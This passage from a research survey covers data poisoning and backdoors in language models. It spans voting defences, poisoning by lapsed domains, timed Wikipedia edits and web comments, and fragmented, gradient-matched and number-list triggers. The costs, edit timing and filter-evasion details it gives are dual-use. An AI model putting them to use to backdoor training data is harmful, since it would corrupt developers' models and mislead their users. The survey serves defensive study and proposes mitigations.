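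In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens, without reducing performance on standard benchmarks.

### Voting between separately trained models

A defence against backdoors needs a guarantee for individual inputs. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one for classifiers. It divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and returns the answer with the most votes. It assigns each sample to a part using a fixed function of that sample's own content, so a poisoned sample cannot move any other sample to a different part. Adding or removing one sample therefore affects only one model and at most one vote.

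Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. An answer is therefore safe as long as the number of samples added or removed is at most half its lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. This limit cannot exceed half the number of models.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With 1,200 models, the vote classified 95.85% of test images correctly, and the guarantee covered 448 added or removed samples for at least half of the images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, 50 models reached an accuracy of 70% and a median guarantee of nine samples. With 1,000 models, the accuracy fell to 45% because each model had 50 photographs to learn from.

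Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee extends to inputs that contain a trigger, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single bad sample can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internals to calculate their worst case, but only for altered labels.

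If each part holds one or more whole sources, the guarantee covers a number of corrupted sources instead of a number of corrupted samples. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each on a different source, and all ten would give the safe answer to some prompt if their data were clean. Suppose also that 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor any one model.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Vote (safe answer to attacker's) |
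|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 samples in each of two sources | 2,000,000 | 8 to 2 |
| 250 samples in each of four sources | 1,000 | 6 to 4 |
| 250 samples in each of six sources | 1,500 | 4 to 6 |

The outcome here depends on how many sources the attacker poisons. Once a source contains enough poison to corrupt its model, adding more makes no difference. The attacker therefore fails with two million poisoned samples in two sources but succeeds with 1,500 in six.

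If the samples were divided at random instead, an attacker with 2,500 documents on one website would place about 250 in each of the ten parts, perhaps enough to win every vote, whereas dividing by source would confine them to one model. Random division would still dilute a smaller attack of 250 documents to about 25 per model, well below the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiment.

Voting by source also depends on the sources being independent. One poisoned page that appears in both Common Crawl and HPLT could affect two votes, and one compromised supplier could corrupt every source it supplies.

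### What voting costs

Total training need not increase, because each sample still goes to only one model. Wang and Feizi trained 16 small image classifiers in 2.9 hours in total, against 5.3 hours for one large one, but classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that a variant of the method was the best of the text defences it compared, but described it as needing a great deal of computation.

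For a large pretraining run, the bigger drawback is that each model learns less. A guarantee against 250 arbitrary documents requires at least 500 models. Dividing the K2 developers' 22 trillion tokens into 500 parts would leave 44 billion for each, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of about 2 billion parameters. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one and would have to run all of them for every answer. Dividing by source needs fewer models, but a model trained only on court opinions will vote badly on questions about programming.

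*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if it uses the most data-efficient learner. This result depends on an unproved conjecture.

### Voting on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method to language models, but only for fine-tuning and preference training. A generated text requires a vote on every token, and changing one token alters the context for all the later ones. In the strictest version, the models vote on each token in turn and continue from the winning one. The paper offers two kinds of guarantee. The first is that poisoning cannot change the text at all, and the second is that it cannot produce a particular harmful text. The second can cover larger attacks because an attacker usually needs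 more votes to produce a particular text than to make just any change.

In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the group issue a different valid command. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

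Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real attack, poisoning 10% of a preference dataset. In one case, dividing the data among 20 models reduced the attack's success from 48.9% to 5.7%, although the guarantee did not cover this much poison. The attack may have weakened because each model trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would fit the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share.

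They still list triggered backdoors as an open problem. A developer can't check the vote on an unknown trigger before release, but it could check the lead on each prompt as it arrives. The guarantee also covers only the data the developer divides. All 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect all 500 votes.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes another way to keep sources apart in language models. Each data owner trains a separate component, called an expert, on its own data, and the developer combines the experts into one model without joint training. The developer can later include or exclude any expert without retraining, so it could remove a source that turned out to be poisoned. Until that source is removed, there is no guarantee against poisoning, because the model selects experts for each input instead of taking a majority vote,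 and a poisoned expert might decide the answer.

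## One attacker on the open web: expired domains compared with comments on many sites

An attacker with no inside access can reach a web dataset either by taking over a few addresses that the dataset already includes or by adding short text to many of other people's pages. Learning theory treats the number of corrupted sources as given, but on the open web that number depends on prices, moderators and the filters applied to web pages before they enter a training set.

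### Buying lapsed domains

LAION-400M, a dataset for training models that connect images with text, contains the web addresses and captions of 408 million images but not the images themselves. Anyone training on it must download the images from the original websites. Publishers of large image datasets distribute addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images can therefore change between the day the publisher compiles the list and the day a developer downloads them.

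In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning. Domain names are leased, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address under it returns. The new owner can replace the images but can't edit the captions or add entries to the list.

The researchers checked which domains in ten such datasets had lapsed and what it would cost to register them. Lapsed domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 41,000 images, for about $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of it for $1,000.

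The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They responded to all of these downloads with an error message.

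They tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures on purchasable domains with the target, choosing pictures whose captions contained a particular wrong label, such as "apple". A model trained on this data gave six of the ten images the wrong label. In a similar test, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged nine out of ten harmless images. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset, about a fortieth of the share an attacker could control by buying $60 worth of domains.

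Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed, a sign that someone might already have carried out this attack. They found one in an older dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. The objection is a fair criticism of the attack's novelty, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the datasets.

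Split-view poisoning matters less for text. Common Crawl, the main source for most language models, publishes the pages themselves, so someone who buys an expired domain can't change the pages already collected. The buyer can only put new text on the domain and hope that a later crawl picks it up.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live pages, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can time an edit to be live at that moment, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

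The timing of the snapshot program was easy to predict. At the time of the study, Wikipedia began a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several copies of the program worked through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. An attacker could estimate when the program would reach an article by taking the time it took to reach that article in the previous snapshot and adding it to the start time of the current one. These estimates were usually right to within about half an hour.

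The attacker must still choose when to edit. An editor may reverse an early edit before the program arrives, while a late edit misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of edits that would get through as

A = average over all articles of (1 − r) × e

Here r is the probability that an editor reverses the edit in time, and e is 1 if the edit comes before the program reaches the article and 0 if it comes after. They estimated r from 18 months of edit records, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. With the best timing, A was 0.065, which is the 6.5% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues relied on.

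The estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article, but it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses. Carlini and colleagues expect these measures would keep an attacker well below 6.5%. They made no edits themselves. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2%.

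A backdoor would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. If 250 poisoned articles are enough, an attacker who edits articles at random needs about 3,850 edits (250/0.065), all timed for the same snapshot. That is a lot of vandalism for one day, but an attacker who picked rarely watched articles would need fewer edits.

### Hashes, delays and official guidance

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Altering the file changes its hash. The dataset's publisher stores a hash for every image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches its hash.

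Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. Two older datasets already had hashes, but most of the programs people used to download them never checked the hashes.

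Developers have a reason to skip the hash check. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Requiring matching hashes would therefore discard more than 60% of the images still available. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional for this reason.

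Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order over a full day. Editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would catch a randomly timed bad edit before the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would then have a day instead of five minutes to react, and would catch 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

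Both fixes became official advice in May 2025, when the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises publishers to attach hashes and re-check their lists periodically, and developers to discard anything that fails the check. It also recommends random or delayed snapshots.

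The advice on general web crawls is much weaker, because a crawl has no original version to compare it with and no trusted editor. The agencies suggest trusting only information that appears on many different websites. They also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. Few language model developers could do without this data. For example, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset.

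One of the guidance's recommendations is to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This advice now looks weak, because Souly and colleagues found five months later that the amount of clean data made almost no difference to whether a backdoor worked.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't have to own a website to put text on it. In an early blog post, *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, vgel predicted a new kind of spam written to manipulate language models instead of human readers. Such spam might not reach a model, because most of what a crawler collects never gets into a training set.

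Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to what got through the step before. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. To imitate how a developer processes web data, they ran the pages through a standard program for extracting a web page's main text, and then through the filters from Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages whose poisoned comments survived extraction passed the filters.

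The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Getting 250 comments into the dataset therefore takes about 186,000 pages chosen at random:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages chosen at random from the crawl | | 186,000 |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 1,300 |
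| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

An attacker can check whether a page has a comment section before trying to post, and so has to post only about 6,300 comments. The other 180,000 pages take only the time a program needs to check them.

The filters act on whole pages, so a 37-word comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it. Poisoned pages passed 5.5% of the time, not far from the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. Choosing pages that are more likely to pass would probably help an attacker more than rewording the comments, particularly since the Dolma 3 filters are public.

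Deduplication is also less effective when it works on whole pages. If an attacker posts the same comment on 250 different pages, a program that compares whole pages will find no duplicates. Graf and colleagues included such a filter, and it made no difference to survival. A program that compared paragraphs might catch the copies, though an attacker could evade it by varying the wording.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That 0.13% is the most an attacker could reach through comments, and an attack on that scale is unlikely because it would require commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

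### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that an attacker cannot poison training data by paying for online advertisements on thousands of websites, because the text of the advertisements never reaches the crawler.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the page's scripts run, so an advertising slot is saved as an empty box with a script that would later run an auction to fill it. Among more than a million slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty boxes and 0.15% were image banners. The researchers could not classify the rest, and they found no text advertisements.

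Some crawlers run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate page in a frame, and browsers stop the main page from accessing the frame's contents. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. About two thirds was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code. The second factor in the formula is therefore practically zero for these advertisements, however many an attacker buys.

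### What the comments did to models

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

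The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean model scored 52.5%, and the three poisoned versions scored 11, 19 and 19 percentage points higher. After all the models were fine-tuned on clean chat and safety examples, the differences shrank to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. These differences do not grow with the amount of poison, so they may be partly noise.

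Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. With 0.1% poison, about 40% of the shift survived fine-tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. The 11 to 19 points came from texts laid out as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Unlabelled texts worked about as well before fine-tuning, but at 1.3 billion parameters they had no effect afterwards.

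Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers behind the 250-document experiment, similarly told Fortune (2025) that preliminary evidence suggested further training on curated, clean data helps the effects of poisoning fade. This may be less true of backdoors, which ordinary clean data does little to correct.

The results also allow a rough check on whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, which gives an estimate of the number of comments in each run. Each row of the table pairs a small model with one about ten times larger whose training data had a tenth of the share of poison, so the two models saw a similar number of comments.

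| Approximate number of comments | Shift in the smaller model | Shift in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.5 points (65 million, 0.01%) | 11.1 points (709 million, 0.001%) |
| 11,000 | 16.0 points (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
| 55,000 | 18.6 points (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 points (709 million, 0.01%) |
| 110,000 | 20.1 points (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

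In three of the four rows, the shifts are within two points of each other, despite the tenfold difference in share. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding and tentatively extends it to an attack without a trigger. But the models in each row also differ in size. The shift also levels off at around 20 points, so the shifts in the last two rows would be similar under almost any theory.

### From 250 documents to 6,300 comments

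Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion rate with the 250-document result and conclude that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their arithmetic is right, but they assume that a comment is as effective as one of the earlier study's documents.

Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than thirty times the length of these comments. The 250 documents contained 420,000 poisoned tokens, while 250 comments contain about 12,500. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned tokens, an attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the dataset and has to post more than 210,000. If it depends on the number of separate examples, 250 may be enough. The gibberish experiment used only one document design, so it doesn't show which number matters. An attacker could write longer comments, but the site's owner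 would easily notice several hundred random tokens under a recipe.

The effects that Graf and colleagues measured also needed far more than 250 comments. The smallest number they used with a 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 10,000. At the estimated survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the training data, and the effect mostly disappeared in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues did not train a model on 250 comments, and they did not plant a backdoor with any number of comments.

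The inclusion rate is also uncertain. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. Instead, they set up private copies of WordPress with default settings, where automated comments went through without an account. But real sites often have spam filters and moderators that an archived page does not show, and some of the 3.4% may have closed their comments years ago. The sample also consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and the crawler might not return after a comment goes up. These obstacles would increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. The estimate also uses one set of data filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

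However, the calculation assumes that the attacker picks pages at random and comments only once on each. A careful attacker could target pages likely to pass the filters and wait for several crawls. A determined attacker could probably get 250 comments into a pretraining dataset, but it is unknown whether that many would affect a model.

### What each identity costs

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) consider datasets drawn from many users of a social network or crowdsourcing site. They assume that the resources an attacker needs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. Compromising one user is fairly easy, but compromising many requires creating and maintaining accounts, controlling devices and avoiding moderators. Developers can make this harder by limiting how much data they accept from each user.

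This is an assumption of their threat model, not a measurement, but it is a sensible one where every contribution needs an identity. We can write the attacker's cost as

cost = (accounts × cost per account) + (posts × cost per post)

The second term is now very small. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of generating another piece of text as close to zero, and lists a capable small model at $0.75 per million input tokens. Output usually costs several times more, but 6,300 comments come to about 315,000 tokens, so the text would cost a few dollars at most. Programs that control a web browser can post the comments.

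The attacker may also need accounts, but many sites don't require them. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or about 23%, accepted posts without an account. An attacker who uses only these pages has to search more of the web to find them, but still posts about 6,300 comments and doesn't have to pay for accounts.

Even where sites require accounts, an attacker may not need a separate one for each site. About 19% of the pages with comments use Facebook's comment system, so a single Facebook account could in principle post on all of them. But the operator of a shared system can see one account posting on thousands of unrelated sites and remove everything it wrote, which no single site owner could do.

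| Route | Attempts for 250 poisoned items | Sources that hold them | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on a lapsed domain | 250 | 1 | one registration |
| Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | about 3,850 | 1 | enough to stay under the editing limits |
| Comments that need no account | about 6,300 | up to 250 | none |
| Comments that need an account | about 6,300 | up to 250 | from one per login service to one per site |

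Poisoning Wikipedia, a single source, may require more identities than posting comments on hundreds of websites. The proportional-cost view fits Wikipedia and large social networks fairly well, but it doesn't fit small websites with open comment forms, where an attacker's main work is writing and running the program that posts the comments. A lone attacker could have the resources for any of these routes.

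### One author and many hosts

In January 2026 a small group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models by feeding bad data to the crawlers that collect their training text. It combines features of both routes, because one group writes the poison while volunteers with their own websites help spread it. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the group asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to the corrupted data. Red Hot Cyber describes the data as code with logic errors that are hard to detect, and reports that there are five organisers, some of them employees of major American AI companies. Futurism also reports that members work for such companies.

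All three accounts rely on one report by the technology news site The Register, whose source was anonymous. They are good evidence that the campaign exists and of how it is meant to work, but they don't establish how many websites joined, whether any developer trained on the code, or whether it had any effect.

The volunteers solve the attacker's identity problem, since they are real people with established websites that developers have no reason to block. However, they supply only links to the text, so if all the links lead to one address, a developer can block that address and lose nothing else. The campaign would be harder to stop if the volunteers published the code on their own pages, because a developer would then have to find it on each site.

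Poison Fountain's organisers were encouraged by the finding that a few hundred documents can backdoor a model. But faulty code meant to make a model worse at programming in general has no trigger, so its share of the data matters. They would probably need to supply a noticeable fraction of all the code in a dataset, which is far more than 250 files.

Other campaigns have many authors as well as many posts. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning reached 46,000 followers within months of being created in January. One of the group's running jokes is that US Vice President J.D. Vance died of rabies. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed an AI summary stating that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vance.

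This was probably not data poisoning. Dellinger attributes the error partly to how the system combined information from several web sources, which happens when a user searches and requires no change to the model. Still, the incident shows that a group of volunteers can get an AI system to repeat a false claim without anyone paying for fake accounts.

### Defences for each route

Developers can defend almost completely against lapsed domains by checking hashes, if they are willing to lose images that changed for innocent reasons. They could lose fewer by checking only domains that have changed owners since the publisher compiled the list, but they would then miss an attacker who breaks into a site without buying it. Carlini and colleagues similarly looked for past attacks by combining changes of ownership with changes of content.

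Hashes do nothing against comments, because the page that the crawler saves is the page as the attacker left it. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the way developers process web pages:

- Comment-aware extraction: the program that extracts the text recognises the comment section, then removes it or applies stricter filters to it than to the article.
- Filtering by provenance: the developer flags pages where anyone can post without an account, or gives them less weight. By the counts above, these are less than 1% of the crawl, so the loss would be small.
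- Comparison between crawls: the developer compares copies of the same page from different dates and treats newly added user text as a higher risk.

Removing all comments would be the most thorough option, but it would also remove a good deal of useful text. Hacker News and Stack Exchange, both among the sources of the K2 models, consist largely of what users post. Developers could keep more of this text by comparing crawls and training only on comments that were still there a month later. Site owners would then have time to delete spam, much as a delayed snapshot gives Wikipedia's editors time to reverse vandalism. This would not help on abandoned blogs, where nobody deletes anything.

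Changing website software may be a better defense. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comments. Its developers could restrict many open comment forms at once by requiring an account by default or limiting how fast one visitor can post. Attackers would then have to pay for identities on those sites, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume they do.

Comments also undermine a rule that the NSA and its partners recommend for web crawls, which is to trust only what appears on many websites. The rule works well against someone who owns one domain, and defeating it would be expensive if an attacker had to buy or break into every additional website. But open comment forms let an attacker post the same claim on thousands of independently owned sites in a few days. Developers who use the rule would need to separate comments from articles first and count only the articles.

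## Fragments that look harmless one at a time

Each comment that Graf and colleagues planted contained the whole message, and each document in the gibberish experiment contained both the trigger and the behaviour. A careful reader could tell from one sample that something was wrong. An attacker might avoid this by splitting the attack into fragments and placing them in different sources, so that someone reviewing only one source would find nothing to flag.

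For this attack to work, a model would have to combine the fragments, which experiments have shown for simple facts and personas. Filters that judge one document at a time would also have to miss them, which experiments have shown for some fine-tuning data. Finally, enough fragments planted in independent sources would have to survive crawling, curation and the rest of training, but none of the experiments described here tests this.

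### A trigger divided among four participants

The idea began in federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with its owners. In each round a server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters. The server then computes

new model = old model + η × average of (participant's copy − old model)

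where η sets how far the model moves. The server never sees the data, so a malicious participant can train on anything.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided a backdoor's trigger among such participants. In its image experiments, the trigger consists of four small bars near a corner. Each of four attackers adds one bar to some of its training images and gives them the same wrong label, such as the digit 2. Nobody trains on an image with all four bars, but the finished model labels such an image "2".

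They compared this with a single attacker who used the complete trigger, and kept the total number of altered pixels in the two attacks within 4% of each other. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both attacks worked at first. Fifty rounds later, the divided attack still succeeded 89% of the time, while the single attacker succeeded only 21% of the time.

The divided attack also did better against two defences. One of them, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose changes look too much alike. Under this defence, the divided attack had reached a success rate of 91.55% by round 30 on MNIST, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker. FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers a smaller weight than the single attacker, but Xie and colleagues explain that the four weights together could still be larger.

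That explanation points to a flaw in the comparison, which matches the number of pixels but not the attack budget, since one side has four attackers and the other has one. In the MNIST persistence test, the four attackers submitted poisoned changes in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker submitted only in round 18.

In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) added the missing comparison, in which four attackers all use the complete trigger. They did 875 training runs on image classifiers.

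| Change in the attack | Average change in success rate, by setting |
|---|---|
| From one attacker to several, all with the complete trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 points |
| From the complete trigger to one piece each, with the same attackers and equal tuning | −16.5 to +18.5 points |

They also repeated the original design. After 100 rounds without attackers, the attack success rate was 8.5 points higher for four participants with one piece of the trigger each than for a single attacker who submitted once, much as Xie and colleagues had found. But it was 22.8 points higher for four participants with the complete trigger, and one attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of them. The advantage came mostly from the extra submissions, and dividing the trigger added little, at least with the bars close together.

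When the pieces were moved to the four corners of the image, however, the divided trigger beat the complete one by up to 18.5 points after 100 clean rounds. Xie and colleagues had found the corner layout weak, and suggested that the pieces were too far apart for the network to recognise as one trigger.

A model trained on pieces of a trigger may not need to combine them. In such models, the most effective single piece activated the backdoor at a median of 86% of the complete trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. None of the 43 piece-trained models that learned the backdoor in the main comparison needed all four pieces to activate it. Training on pieces had mostly produced several small backdoors that each worked alone.

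The experiment is poor evidence that fragments can look harmless one at a time, because any human checker would catch a picture of a 7 labeled "2". It escapes notice in federated learning because nobody checks the participants' data.

Later defences look for odd patterns in the submitted changes, with mixed results. According to *TrojanDam* (2025), the FreqFed defence detected over 90% of the poisoned changes at first, yet the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time by round 600. Detection later fell below 80% and the backdoor's success rate passed 90%. Lian and colleagues found that defences of this general type filtered out divided and complete triggers about equally.

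They also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for a small pattern that makes it assign any image to one class, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. This weakened both the single pieces and the whole trigger, but the corner-divided backdoor's success rate was still 23 points higher afterwards than the complete one's. They examined fifteen papers that had used the divided attack as a test case, and none reported whether a single piece still worked after the defence.

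### What a model can infer from scattered documents

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides better evidence that models can combine fragments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a known city and a place with a code name, such as "City 50337". One distance, say 16,900 km from Sydney, puts the place somewhere on a large circle. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third is usually enough to identify the place, in this case Paris, although that fact does not appear in any of the documents.

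The experiment used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. To prevent shortcuts, the researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city and added noise to the distances. When asked directly which city a code name stood for, the ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer in other questions. Given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods of neighbouring countries, they put 57% of the probability on the correct food.

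To check that the models did not simply favor certain answers, the researchers measured how often they gave the same answers under the wrong code names. The models did clearly better with the right ones. The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, and the model essentially failed when it could not reason step by step.

In another task, each document held the result of one coin flip. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of documents isn't enough to identify the coin. The researchers could tell which coin a model had learned from the probabilities it assigned after training in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where they compared the two. Current models are much stronger,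 so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

The experiment is an incomplete model of an attack. Each fine-tuning set contained only one narrow task. The code name linking the fragments helped the model, and would equally help a reviewer who thought to search for it. In a version without names, the models did poorly, though still better than the baseline. The models also learned facts rather than bad behavior.

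In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that biographical details that were each harmless could together lead a model to adopt a persona. According to Clarke and colleagues, training on 90 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones produced a persona that appeared only with the trigger, while training on the 90 alone produced one that also appeared without it. Almost anyone could supply 90 examples, but in this study they were all in one fine-tuning set.

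A developer may find it hard to prevent such effects by adjusting training settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how strongly a persona learned in one subject spreads to another. For each pair of subjects, the relationship was nearly the same across model families and sizes. Changing ordinary training settings generally could not limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned from the data. However, updating only the last three layers could preserve the wanted learning without the unsafe spread.

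### Poison with no visible sign of the behaviour

A model's ability to combine fragments is dangerous only if the fragments get past review. Bouaziz and colleagues designed poison that shares no sequence of words with the behaviour it teaches. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, but an attacker could use the same method.

They first choose a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens. They then calculate the gradient that training on this pair would produce. Finally they search for other texts whose combined gradient points the same way, by maximising

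cos(gradient of the secret pair, sum of the gradients of the poisoned texts)

A cosine of 1 would mean that training on the poisoned texts changes the model in exactly the direction that training on the secret would. The model can then learn the secret without training on it.

They trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.003% of the tokens. For a five-token secret, they counted how often the right token was among the model's twenty most likely, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. The rate was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not lower these rates. A cruder method, which scattered pairs of tokens from the secret through random text, did much worse. Inserting the secret itself worked best.

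The number of poisoned tokens again mattered more than their share. A 360-million-parameter model trained with about 150,000 poisoned tokens scored 25% when the dataset had 5 billion tokens, 25% at 10 billion and 20% at 20 billion.

However, the poisoned texts were gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality. A filter can therefore remove this poison by checking each document separately, without any information about the secret. The researchers had not tried to make the poison look natural. They also inserted the texts repeatedly, so deduplication would probably have removed most of the copies.

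Clarke and colleagues have a stronger case. Besides the obsolete bird names described earlier, they used lists of numbers. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only correctly formatted lists of integers, so there was no German in the data and nothing for a reviewer to object to. (A model's outputs can carry its traits in this way when the model trained on them has the same starting point.)

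A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German answers, so longer training does not explain the result. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect vanished in all nine settings tested.

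They propose a simple statistical model of the mechanism. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

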